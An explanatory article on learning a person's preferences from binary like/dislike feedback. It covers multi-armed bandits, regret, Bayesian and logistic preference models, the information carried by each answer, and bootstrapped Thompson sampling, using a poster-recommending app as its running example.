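# Learning a person's preferences from like and dislike answers: bootstrapped Thompson sampling, exploitation and exploration

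## What is the problem of learning a person's taste from likes and dislikes?

Many programs learn what a person wants by showing one item at a time and asking whether the person likes it. A dating app shows a profile or a music service plays a song, and the person swipes or taps a thumb. *Uncertainty Guided Recommendation with Bandits*, by Baccas, Du and colleagues, gives Tinder and Spotify as examples of services where feedback is easy to get, arrives at once and can improve the next recommendation. The difficulty is that the program must use the same recommendations both to learn the person's taste and to satisfy it.

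A candidate is anything the program could show, such as a song, an image or a chatbot's reply. The proposal is the candidate it picks in a round, and binary feedback is an answer of like or dislike to a single proposal.

### The interaction loop

Take a print shop's app that learns which posters a customer likes, starting with no information about that customer. It works like this:

1. The app has a pool of candidates, here the posters in the shop's catalogue.
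2. It picks one poster and shows it.
3. The customer answers "like" or "dislike".
4. The app adds the answer to its record and updates its preference model, a function that gives the probability that this customer likes a given candidate.
5. It uses the updated model to pick the next proposal, and the loop returns to step 3.

The horizon is the number of proposals the app will get to make. If a customer gives up after twenty posters, the horizon is twenty, and the app usually cannot know that number in advance.

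Step 4 alone is an ordinary statistical task of fitting a model to a set of answers. The loop as a whole is harder because the app's choices determine which answers exist. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) contrasts standard supervised learning, which works passively from historical data, with systems that generate their own training data by interacting with users. If the app shows only landscapes, it collects plenty of answers about landscapes but none about film posters, and fitting the model more carefully will not supply the missing answers.

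Even the answers the app does collect can be misleading. Suppose the customer likes half of all map posters. The app shows one map. If the customer dislikes it, the app never shows another map, and if the customer likes it, the app shows one more. Half the time the app records a single dislike, a quarter of the time a like and a dislike, and a quarter of the time two likes. The recorded share of likes averages 37.5%, although the true share is 50%. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) makes the general point that how often an algorithm tries an option can depend on earlier results, so its results do not behave like a sample of fixed size, and the usual error formulas need a more careful argument.

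### Exploitation and exploration

Exploitation means proposing the candidate with the highest estimated chance of a like. Exploration means proposing a candidate whose appeal is still uncertain, in order to learn from the answer. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far and trying others that might give higher rewards later.

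The app has to make this choice from its first proposal to a new customer. It can show the shop's most popular poster, which will probably please the customer but may reveal little about their own taste. Or it can show a random poster, but Baccas and colleagues see a danger that a few terrible recommendations will drive the customer away for good.

The value of exploration depends on the horizon, the number of proposals remaining. Suppose the app offers two styles of poster and treats each style as one candidate, which it can propose repeatedly. It knows from long experience that the customer likes 60% of botanical prints. It has not yet tried concert posters, and the customer likes either 90% or 10% of them, with equal probability. The expected chance of a like for a concert poster is therefore 50%, so if only one proposal remains, the app should show a botanical print.

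Now suppose ten proposals remain. Showing botanical prints every time yields 6 expected likes. Alternatively, the app can start with a concert poster, then continue with concert posters after a like or return to botanical prints after a dislike. The first poster has a 50% chance of a like, and a like raises the expected chance for the next poster to 82%. Each of the nine later rounds is then worth 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.71 expected likes, so the total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.71 = 6.89. Compared with showing only botanical prints, this plan loses 0.1 expected likes in the first round and gains about one over the other nine. With only two proposals left, it yields 1.21 expected likes, against 1.20 for botanical prints alone.

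### The multi-armed bandit and regret

The standard mathematical form of this problem is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. There are $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. In each round $t$, the algorithm picks an arm $a_t$ and collects a reward. For the poster app, the arms are the candidates, $T$ is the horizon, and the reward is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike.

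Slivkins sets out the assumptions of the basic model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, which likes and dislikes satisfy trivially. Each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a distribution that stays the same from round to round, which is a strong assumption about a person. The algorithm observes only the reward of the arm it picked. This last condition, known as bandit feedback, makes exploration necessary. An investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how all the others did, and so loses no information by choosing. A shop that sells an app at one price can infer that the buyer would also have paid less. The poster app learns nothing about a poster it did not show, at least if the arms have nothing in common.

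The usual measure of performance is regret: the expected likes lost by not having shown the best candidate every time. Write $\mu(a)$ for the probability that the person likes candidate $a$, and $\mu^\star$ for the highest of these probabilities. Regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^\star \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose the customer likes 80% of botanical prints, 50% of maps and 20% of abstracts, and in ten rounds the app shows six botanical prints, three maps and one abstract. Showing ten botanical prints would have given the highest expected number of likes, 8. The app's choices had an expected total of 4.8 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 6.5, so its regret is 1.5. Regret is calculated from the probabilities rather than the customer's answers, so a botanical print that happens to draw a dislike adds nothing to it. The app cannot compute its own regret because it does not know the true probabilities.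 Regret is therefore used in theoretical work and in simulations where the experimenter has set the probabilities.

The app can keep regret low without learning everything about a person's taste. *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (2024) states that the objective is to minimize cumulative regret, not to learn the full reward function of every arm. Once the app has good evidence that the customer dislikes abstracts, it gains nothing by finding out whether the customer likes 20% or 25% of them.

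The horizon plays the same role in the theory as in the two-style example. Slivkins analyses a simple scheme that tries every arm $N$ times and then stays with whichever did best. The trials add at most $NK$ to the regret. The chosen arm may still be worse than the best one, by an amount per round that shrinks like $\sqrt{\log T / N}$, and this loss can recur for up to $T$ rounds. The two sources of regret balance when $N$ is roughly $(T/K)^{2/3}$, up to a slowly growing logarithmic factor. A session eight times as long therefore justifies about four times as many trials, which take up half as large a share of the session.

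The bandit model fits posters poorly in one respect, because a gambler can pull the same lever repeatedly but a customer has little use for seeing a poster they have already judged. Baccas and colleagues remove each item from the pool once they have recommended it, so the ideal is to show the items in order from best to worst. They add up the ratings in that order, weighting each rating 1% less than the one before. Regret is the amount by which the program's chosen order, scored the same way, falls short of that total.

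### When candidates share features

In the basic bandit, a like for one arm carries no information about any other, so with ten thousand posters and a horizon of fifty, the app would learn nothing about most of them. But posters resemble one another. The shop can describe each by numbers for its subject, colours and period, and the app can assume that the customer's answers depend on those features. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, gives the chance of a like as $\sigma(u \cdot v)$, where $v$ lists the candidate's features, $u$ lists the weights this person puts on them, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The app then only has to learn $u$, which may have just a few dozen entries however large the catalogue is.

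Russo and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends a route to work each day and asks the driver to answer yes or no to whether it was desirable. Their road network is twenty stages long and has 184,756 possible routes, far too many to try. But the chance of a yes depends on the total travel time, which is the sum of the times on each stretch of road. Each answer therefore gives information about every stretch the driver used, and so about all the other routes that include any of those stretches.

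Shared features also add a reason to explore. In the basic bandit, the only reason to try a doubtful arm is that it might be the best. With features, the app may show a poster that is unlikely to be the favourite, because the answer will improve its predictions for several hundred similar ones. Errors can spread in the same way. If the features leave out what the customer cares about, one misread answer can lower the predictions for a whole group of posters.

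Features of the candidates differ from context, the bandit literature's term for facts about the person or the moment that the algorithm observes before it chooses, such as location or device type. With context, there may be no single best arm, so the algorithm has to learn which arm suits each situation.

### Pleasing throughout, or finding one winner

A customer who browses for amusement wants to enjoy the posters as they come. A customer with one bare wall wants to leave with the right poster, and may not mind looking at a dozen wrong ones on the way. Regret as defined above suits the browser. For the customer with the bare wall, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use simple regret. After $n$ rounds the algorithm recommends one arm $J_n$, and its simple regret is

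$$r_n = \mu^\star - \mu(J_n).$$

The formula does not depend on what happened during the $n$ rounds. In a medical trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are ill, so every wrong treatment does harm and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm, by contrast, tests several versions of a cream before it sells one, and only the quality of the cream it sells matters.

The two goals overlap. If the algorithm recommends each arm with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it played that arm, expected simple regret is exactly expected cumulative regret divided by $n$, so a strategy that pleases throughout also ends with a decent recommendation. Yet Bubeck and colleagues prove that in the long run no strategy can do best at both. The slower a strategy guarantees that its cumulative regret will grow, the higher the floor under its simple regret. At the slowest possible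 growth, which is logarithmic in $n$, simple regret can fall no faster than a power of $n$. Showing all candidates equally often makes it fall exponentially. (The theorem covers three or more candidates with different chances of a like, none of them certain, and holds for at least one way of ordering them.)

The reason is that a strategy with low cumulative regret soon stops testing candidates that look poor. If the best poster happens to get dislikes in its first few showings, it looks poor too, and it rarely gets the extra showings that would correct the mistake.

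The conflict is milder in a single session with one person than the theorem suggests. The same paper finds, by analysis and in simulations, that a strategy designed for low cumulative regret can also end with the better recommendation when the number of rounds is small or moderate. A session of twenty or fifty posters may well fall in that range.

### Thompson's idea and the three strategies

In 1933 William R. Thompson considered how to choose between two medical treatments when it is not known which is better. He proposed using the results so far to compute the probability that each treatment is the better one, then choosing the next patient's treatment at random with those probabilities.

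His motive was "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", as quoted in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026). His design seems to have been the first adaptive trial design proposed, according to the review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020). Researchers largely ignored it for decades, until internet companies began choosing advertisements and web pages for millions of visitors.

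For the poster app, Thompson's idea is one of three ways to carry out step 5 of the loop. The greedy strategy exploits in every round by showing the current favourite. Pure exploration chooses proposals only to learn from the answers. Bootstrapped Thompson sampling refits the preference model to a randomly resampled copy of the answers and shows the candidate that the refitted model rates best. The best choice among the three depends partly on the goal. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) points out that even the original form of Thompson sampling can perform poorly when the length of the learning phase is a key consideration.

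### Likes, star ratings and comparisons

A like or dislike gives about the least information a person can give about a proposal, whereas a star rating also conveys how strongly the person feels. For part of their evaluation, Baccas and colleagues convert film ratings by counting one and two stars as negative and three to five as positive, so a film the viewer found passable counts the same as a favourite. This loss of detail affects what the program optimizes for as well as how fast it learns. A system that maximizes likes will choose a poster that the customer has a 95% chance of finding pleasant enough over one that the customer has an 80% chance of loving.

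In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two candidates and picks one. According to Stanford's slides, people often find this easier than giving an absolute score, and do it more reliably. This supports replacing star ratings more than replacing likes, since a like or dislike requires much less judgement than a score. Comparisons are also good for ordering candidates. If the customer likes two posters, those answers don't show which one they prefer, but a single comparison can.

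Comparisons lack a zero point. In a common model, the chance that a customer picks poster A over poster B is $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, where $s$ is the appeal of each poster to this customer. Adding the same amount to every poster's appeal leaves these chances unchanged, so the app could rank the posters perfectly and still be unable to predict whether the customer would hang any of them on a wall. With binary feedback, the chance of a like for poster A is $\sigma(s_A)$, which depends on the absolute level of appeal.

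Comparisons also complicate regret, because each round shows two candidates. The slides distinguish strong regret, which counts the worse of the pair, from weak regret, which counts the better. They also allow for circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In that case no candidate beats all the others, so "best" needs a new definition. Likes and dislikes avoid that problem because each candidate has its own probability of a like, and at least one candidate always has the highest.

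## How does the system turn likes and dislikes into a model of the person?

In the simplest preference model, the print shop's app counts a customer's likes and dislikes for each kind of poster and estimates a like rate for each kind. A more useful model uses the posters' features.

### A like rate for each kind of candidate

Suppose the customer has liked three botanical prints and disliked one. The observed rate is 75%, but a customer who likes 50% or 90% of botanical prints could easily have given the same four answers. The app therefore needs a posterior rather than a single estimate. The posterior is the probability it gives each possible preference model after the answers so far.

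The usual choice for a single like rate $\theta$ is the Beta distribution. Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set its shape. Its density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$ and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the update rule, in which a like adds one to $\alpha$ and a dislike adds one to $\beta$. The rule is simple because a like has probability $\theta$, so observing one multiplies the density by $\theta$, which raises the exponent of $\theta$ by one. The usual start is Beta(1,1), under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

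After three likes and one dislike, the app's estimate is Beta(4,2), with a mean of 67% and a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The mean is below the observed 75% because the app starts with one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike. After thirty likes and ten dislikes, the estimate is Beta(31,11), with a mean of 74% and a standard deviation of 7 points.

The spread of the Beta distribution measures model uncertainty, which is doubt about which preference model is right. This uncertainty shrinks as the person gives more answers. Answer noise, the variation in a person's answers about the same candidate, remains even when the app's estimate of the like rate is exact.

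A tally of likes and dislikes for each kind of poster cannot distinguish inconsistent answers from varied taste within that kind. A customer who likes 50% of maps may be undecided about every map, or may love old sea charts and dislike subway maps. As in the basic bandit, an answer about one kind of poster also gives no information about the others.

### The logistic model

The logistic model deals with both problems by working with features. The Stanford slides' formula for the chance of a like needs only one addition, a constant $b$:

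$$P(\text{like}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ now stands for the poster's features, $w$ for this customer's weights and $b$ for the customer's general leniency. Suppose the features are "map", "bright colours" and "printed before 1950", each 1 or 0, and the customer's weights are 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, with $b = -0.4$. An old map in muted colours scores 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.3, so the chance of a like is 79%. A bright modern map scores 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 0, so the chance is 50%. A weight acts on the odds of a like, so being a map multiplies them by $e^{1.2}$, about 3.3, whatever the poster's other features.

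Leniency matters even though it never changes the order in which one customer's posters rank. Without it, the app attributes a harsh customer's many dislikes to the posters' features. If most of the posters shown were maps, it will predict that the customer dislikes maps. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, note that some people rate harshly and others generously across the board. Leniency is easy to include. Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, append a feature that always equals 1, and its weight serves as $b$.

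The weighted sum cannot represent a customer who likes maps only if they are old, unless someone adds "old map" as a separate feature. The Gaussian process, a more flexible alternative in Stanford's slides, replaces the weighted sum with an unknown function and assumes only that similar candidates have similar appeal. But the system then has to estimate much more from the same few answers.

### Fitting the weights

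To fit the model, the app looks for weights that make the recorded answers probable without straying far from a starting guess. Chapelle and Li write this as minimizing

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i (w_i - m_i)^2 + \sum_j \log\left(1 + e^{-y_j\, w \cdot x_j}\right),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a like and −1 for a dislike, and $w$ now includes $b$. The second sum is the misfit, which grows when the model gave a low probability to the answer the customer gave. The first is a penalty for moving each weight $w_i$ away from its starting guess $m_i$, and $q_i$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

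Without the penalty, the misfit after a single like would keep shrinking as the weight grew, so the best weight would be infinite and the app would predict a like with certainty. With the penalty, one feature, a starting guess of 0 and $q = 1$, one like moves the weight to 0.40 and the predicted chance of a like from 50% to 60%. Ten likes for posters with that feature move the prediction to 84%.

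In Bayesian terms, the penalty is equivalent to assuming, before any answers arrive, that each weight follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with centre $m_i$ and variance $1/q_i$. The fitted weights are then the peak of the posterior.

The peak of the posterior is easy to find, but the full distribution is hard to compute. Each answer multiplies the bell curve by a logistic factor, and the product is not a standard distribution. To turn it into probabilities, the app would have to divide by its total over all possible weights, and no formula gives that total. *PG-TS* (2018), a paper on Thompson sampling with logistic models, calls the posterior intractable for this reason. A computer can approximate the total for one weight by adding up values on a fine grid, but thirty weights with only ten grid points each would require $10^{30}$ evaluations.

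The Laplace approximation substitutes a bell curve that matches the posterior at its peak:

1. Find the fitted weights $\hat{w}$, as above.
2. Measure how sharply the posterior falls away from the peak. When every starting variance is 1, the answer is the matrix $G = I + \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j x_j^{\top}$, where $p_j$ is the fitted chance of a like for poster $j$.
3. Treat the weights as following a bell curve with centre $\hat{w}$ and covariance $G^{-1}$.

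In the example with one feature and one like, the approximation gives a weight of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.90. The exact posterior, computed on a grid, has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91, so the approximation is very close in this case.

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.25 for a poster with a 50% chance of a like and 0.0475 for one with a 95% chance. An answer about the second poster therefore adds about a fifth as much precision.

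Chapelle and Li simplify further by keeping only the diagonal of $G$, which means storing one variance per weight. They tested the result on real advertisements with simulated clicks, and their 95% intervals contained the true click rate 95.1% of the time. That is excellent calibration, but the test had about 13,000 page views an hour, and a logistic model generated the clicks, so the model's form was correct by construction. A poster app with twenty answers has neither advantage. It may also need the information outside the diagonal. If every map it has shown was also old, the answers don't show whether the customer likes maps or likes old things. The diagonal version ignores the resulting correlation between the two weights, which the full matrix records.

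Russo and colleagues also describe bootstrapping, an alternative to the Laplace approximation that refits the model to resampled answers and can approximate more complicated posteriors.

### Starting from other people's answers

A new customer has given no answers, but thousands of earlier customers have. Their records can supply the features, the starting guess, or both.

*Seamlessly Unifying Attributes and Items* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2020) trains a model on existing users' histories. The model gives every item and every user a list of numbers, chosen so that the items a user prefers score higher for that user. Nobody has to decide in advance that colour or period matters. An item's list serves as its features $x$, and a user's list serves as their weights. A new user starts with the average of the existing users' weights. The paper avoids the intractable posterior by treating each answer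 as a measurement on a continuous scale with bell-curve noise. The posterior can then be computed exactly, but every answer about a given item adds the same precision, whether or not the model predicted it.

The average is a sensible starting point for a customer with average taste. Maerten and colleagues try to improve on it by finding similar people. They collected about 70,000 slider ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images, with 15 people rating each image. Once a new person has rated 15 images, their program averages the features of those images, giving more weight to the higher-rated ones. It then finds the five known users with the most similar averages and combines what it has learned about them. The model also uses details such as age, gender and nationality.

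Given two images, the program predicted which one a new person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, slightly better than the 64.3% for the best general model, which makes the same prediction for everybody. That gap may overstate the value of personalization, because Maerten and colleagues trained their model partly on ratings from the same collection and used the general one without further training. A harder test used only pairs that different people ranked in opposite orders, where a general model can do no better than chance. On those pairs, the program was right 61.4% of the time for people whose earlier ratings were in its training data, but only 55.2% for new people. This suggests that a system can learn a good deal about shared taste from other people's answers, but not much about how a new person's taste differs.

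The starting guess should count for less when customers differ more. Suppose past customers liked 30% of abstracts on average. The app could start a new customer at Beta(3,7), which has a mean of 30% and counts as ten imaginary answers. After two likes, its estimate would be 42%, compared with 75% from a Beta(1,1) start. If most customers do like close to 30% of abstracts, 42% is the better estimate. If they divide into people who love abstracts and people who hate them, the average describes hardly anyone, and the ten imaginary answers will slow the app's learning for much of a short session. In the logistic model, $q_i$ sets how strongly the starting guess counts for each weight, so it should be larger for weights on which customers agree more.

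### What one answer is worth

Information theory puts a ceiling on how much the app can learn from a single answer. The unit is the bit, the information in an answer when both answers were equally likely. If the app expects a like with probability $p$, the answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

| Expected chance of a like | Bits if the customer likes it | Bits if the customer dislikes it | Average |
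|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |

The app learns least from the safest proposal. If it predicts a 95% chance that the person will like a poster, a dislike is very informative but happens only one time in twenty. The other nineteen times, the person's answer just matches the prediction.

$H$ of the average prediction is an upper limit on what an answer can reveal about taste, because part of the unpredictability may be noise in the answers. The customer in the earlier example likes 60% of botanical prints and either 90% or 10% of concert posters, with equal probability. The app knows the botanical rate from long experience, so the next answer about a botanical print adds nothing to its knowledge of the rate, even though the app can't predict that answer. The information about taste is $H$ of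 the average prediction minus the $H$ that would remain if the app knew the true rate. For a concert poster, this is $H(0.5) - H(0.1) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits.

The same calculation shows how careless answers increase the number the app needs. Suppose the customer's taste matches one of 1,000 profiles, all equally likely at the start. If the customer answers without error and every proposal splits the remaining profiles in half, ten answers are enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Now suppose that 10% of answers flip at random, because the customer's thumb slips or mood changes. Each answer then carries at most 0.53 bits, and the app needs about 19 answers. Both figures are best cases, since a catalogue may not contain a poster that splits the remaining profiles evenly.

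Noise slows learning more when the app chooses posters the customer will probably like. If each poster has a 90% chance of matching the customer's taste, an error-free answer carries 0.47 bits, and identifying one profile takes at least 22 answers. If 10% of answers are flipped, each carries only 0.21 bits, and the app needs about 48.

### How consistent people are

People do contradict themselves. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave a trailer the same rating. About half gave two different ratings, and 15% gave three or more. These figures overstate the problem for likes and dislikes, because a person who wavers between four stars and five would presumably have tapped "like" both times.

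Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had already studied this kind of noise in recommender systems. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, used it to estimate how much information a rating carries about the preference behind it. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so they compared two ratings that the same person gave the same film at different times. One rating can't carry more information about the other than it carries about the preference, so the comparison gives a lower bound. The bound holds if the preference stays the same and nothing else links the two ratings. If a person remembers their first rating and repeats it, the second condition fails and the figure is too high.

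For a two-point scale, the bound came to 0.423 bits per rating. By a rough calculation, this means that about 7% of answers are flipped and the two ratings disagree on about 14% of films, if people like half of the films and every answer is equally likely to flip. The 10% in the example above is therefore a plausible order of magnitude, at least for films.

Real noise is unlikely to be spread so evenly. A person probably wavers most over candidates they feel lukewarm about, and the logistic model already allows for that by predicting a like with about 50% chance near a score of 0 and with near-certainty, one way or the other, at extreme scores. It doesn't allow for accidental taps. If the model gives a poster a 99% chance of a like and the customer taps "dislike" by accident, that one answer adds as much misfit as six or seven answers the model gave a 50% chance, and the fit shifts to accommodate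 it. A simple fix is to assume that a share $\varepsilon$ of answers is flipped regardless of the poster, which changes the prediction to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the predicted chance of a like stays between 10% and 90%, and no single answer can change the weights very much.

### Likes against finer scales

A finer scale could carry more information, but people might answer it more slowly or less often. Kluver and colleagues measured the information per rating in older film data on three scales. The two-point scale carried 0.423 bits, the six-point scale about twice that, at 0.825, and the ten-point scale no more than the six-point one, at 0.813.

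In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen (2011) measured the effort that rating takes. In their online survey, 348 people gave 12,847 ratings of films and product reviews on four scales.

| Scale | Seconds per film | Share of items rated | Share of people who liked the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 3.91 | 73.9% | 54% |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 69.5% | 83% |

Rating times for thumbs and stars did not differ by a statistically significant amount across the whole survey. A 100-point slider was clearly slower, at 5.13 seconds per film, and a single "like" button was faster, at 3.12 seconds. The survey awarded points for speed, so people may take longer in ordinary use.

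Combining the two studies, Kluver and colleagues estimate that the two-point scale yields 0.108 bits per second and the ten-point scale 0.188, so the finer scale gives more information even after allowing for time. The two studies used different groups of people, and Kluver and colleagues had not yet run the experiment that would test the estimate directly. But a thumbs rating gives 0.423 bits and a ten-point rating 0.813, so a service would need nearly twice as many thumbs ratings to learn the same amount. In Sparling and Sen's study, thumbs brought only about 6% more ratings than stars did.

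The case for asking for likes and dislikes instead of five-star ratings is stronger when the extra fraction of a second or moment's thought that stars require would make people stop answering, as it might when they are swiping through profiles. The case is weaker when experiencing the item takes most of the time, because choosing among five stars adds almost nothing to the time a listener has already spent on a three-minute song.

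More recently, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had 360 people use one of six interfaces to give feedback to a program, which adjusted its designs in response, to get a better news summary or better photo colours. People who rated a single version on a slider went through more rounds than people who rated several versions at once or chose between two, and took longer per version than those who rated several. Ou and colleagues recommend letting people rank a list and show how far apart the items are. They name Tinder and Twitter as services that ask for a yes-or-no response to one item, but they didn't test such a button, so the study is stronger evidence against judging items one at a time than against likes themselves.

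Fine scales also record differences that people may not intend. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs of images with nearly equal slider scores, their program's accuracy rose from 66% to almost 80%. They conclude that many of the small differences were noise.

### Strength and reasons

The logistic model gives every poster a score, but the score reflects only how reliably the customer taps "like", not how strongly they like the poster. No number of further answers will distinguish the posters the customer loves from those they merely find pleasant, because the customer taps "like" for both.

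If a customer dislikes a poster of a modern map in bright colours, the app can't tell whether the reason was the subject, the colours or the period. When the penalties on the feature weights are equal, the fitted model attributes the dislike equally to each of the poster's features, including any the customer likes. Later answers can show which feature the customer dislikes if the app offers posters that have some of these features without the others, such as an old map in bright colours. If the catalogue has no such posters, the app still can't tell.

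The alternative is to ask about the features themselves. Li and colleagues built a program that can recommend items and also ask whether a person likes an attribute, such as a style of music. If the person says yes, it drops every item without that attribute, so one answer may remove thousands of candidates. But a person who says they like maps may reject most of the maps they see. Maerten and colleagues describe a system called ViPer, which asks people to comment in their own words on a set of reference images when they sign up. A language model then extracts the visual attributes they mention. Writing comments takes far more effort than tapping like or dislike, but the person has to do it only once.

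## How does bootstrapped Thompson sampling choose the next proposal?

Thompson sampling picks a poster by drawing one preference model at random from the posterior and proposing the candidate with the highest score under that model. The bootstrapped version refits the model to randomly altered answers instead of drawing from the posterior, which helps when the posterior is hard to draw from, as with the logistic model.

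### Exact Thompson sampling

The method is simplest when the app treats each style of poster as one candidate and keeps a Beta distribution for each style's like rate. In every round, the app does the following:

1. It draws one like rate at random from each style's Beta distribution.
2. It proposes the style with the highest drawn rate.
3. It updates that style's Beta distribution with the customer's answer.

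The greedy strategy differs only in the first step, where it uses the mean of each Beta distribution instead of a random draw. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) applies Thompson sampling with Beta distributions to a robot that talks to the public, recording each interaction as a success or a failure.

Step 1 draws a plausible like rate, not a plausible answer, and Russo and colleagues warn that people often confuse the two. Suppose thousands of answers show that a customer likes 60% of botanical prints and 40% of maps. The drawn rates will be very close to 60% and 40%, so the app will propose botanical prints almost every time. If it instead simulated one answer for each style and broke ties at random, it would propose maps 40% of the time, however many answers it had. Drawn like rates vary only as much as the model uncertainty, so exploration stops when that uncertainty is gone.

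Thompson sampling proposes each style with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the answers so far. Write $\theta$ for the customer's true like rates and $\hat\theta$ for the drawn ones. The app doesn't know $\theta$, but the posterior gives the probability of each possible value, and $\hat\theta$ comes from that same posterior. Any statement about the rates is therefore as likely to hold for $\hat\theta$ as for $\theta$, including the statement that style $a$ has the highest rate. Since the app proposes $a$ exactly when $a$ has the highest drawn rate,

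$$P(\text{propose } a) = P(\hat\theta_a \text{ is highest}) = P(\theta_a \text{ is highest} \mid \text{answers}).$$

The right-hand side is an integral over all possible preference models. *Thompson Sampling with the Online Bootstrap* (Eckles and Kaptein, 2014) points out that the app never has to compute the integral, because a single random draw produces a proposal with the right probabilities.

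Russo and colleagues illustrate the result with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in two of five. Thompson sampling picks the first option about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second practically never. The greedy strategy would pick the first every time, so we would probably never learn whether the third is better. A common remedy is to follow the greedy choice in most rounds and pick at random in the rest. But the random rounds try the second option, which is almost certainly not the best, as often as the third.

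When posters share features, the app draws a complete set of weights $w$ and scores every poster with it. A draw with a high weight for maps raises the scores of all the maps. If the shop doesn't want to repeat posters, the app picks the highest-scoring poster it has not yet shown.

### The bootstrap version

The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, measures how much an estimate might vary by refitting it to many randomly altered copies of the data. Osband and Van Roy (2015), in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, turn it into a way of choosing proposals:

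1. Add artificial data, meaning invented answers such as one like and one dislike for each style.
2. Randomly resample or reweight the real and artificial answers together.
3. Fit the preference model to the result.
4. Propose the candidate that this fit rates best.
5. Record the person's real answer and return to step 1.

The app needs to fit only one model per round. *A Practical Method for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems Using Decision Trees* (2017) explains that fitting a single model to a single altered copy of the data is equivalent to fitting a thousand models to a thousand altered copies and picking one at random, and takes much less computation. The paper also notes that the method works with any program that fits a model to data, including logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks.

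The method adds artificial data because resampling can only reuse existing answers. If the customer has seen one abstract and disliked it, the like rate for abstracts is zero in every altered copy of the real answers. Adding an artificial like lets some fits estimate a higher rate, so the app will occasionally try abstracts again. Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, had already combined a form of the bootstrap with a genuine prior, but used it to estimate unknown quantities rather than to choose what to try.

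The artificial answers can also carry prior information. For example, three likes and seven dislikes reproduce the Beta(3,7) start for abstracts. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses an expert's recorded preferences to start a bootstrapped form of posterior sampling.

When there are many candidates, adding artificial answers for every one is a problem. In a model with shared features, two for each of ten thousand posters would far outweigh the twenty real answers. Osband and Van Roy suggest instead drawing a small number of artificial answers at random in each round, so that the designer can set their weight relative to the real ones.

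### Three ways to resample

Efron's original method draws answers with replacement. From ten recorded answers, the app copies one at random, puts it back and repeats until it has ten copies. Some answers appear several times, and each has a 35% chance of not appearing at all. If a style has only one or two answers, the sample may include none of them, leaving the app with no estimate for that style, unless it resamples each style separately. The app must also keep every past answer, which is why *An Online Bootstrap for Time Series* (2023) rules this method out for data that arrive continuously.

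The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981, keeps every answer but gives each a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1. About 63% of the weights fall below 1, and 5% exceed 3. The fitting program treats an answer with a weight of 2.5 as two and a half identical answers. No weight is zero, so every style keeps an estimate. Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026) emphasize that a program that fits a model by minimizing its errors can also produce approximate posterior draws if those errors are randomly weighted.

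Eckles and Kaptein avoid refitting from scratch by maintaining an ensemble, a fixed number $J$ of models fitted to different versions of the data. When a new answer arrives, the program flips a coin for each model and updates that model with the answer only if the coin lands heads. To choose a proposal in the logistic case, the program would pick one model at random and show the proposal that model rates highest. For separate styles, Eckles and Kaptein pick a model independently for each style, which gives many more combinations of estimates from the same ensemble.

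The coin-flip scheme takes little computation because the program never reprocesses old answers. For separate styles, each member is a count of likes and a count of dislikes for each style, and an update adds one to a count. The work per round depends on $J$ but not on the number of earlier answers. With 1,000 members, 10,000 answers require about 5 million updates. Refitting once per round would process 1 answer, then 2, then 3 and so on, about 50 million in total.

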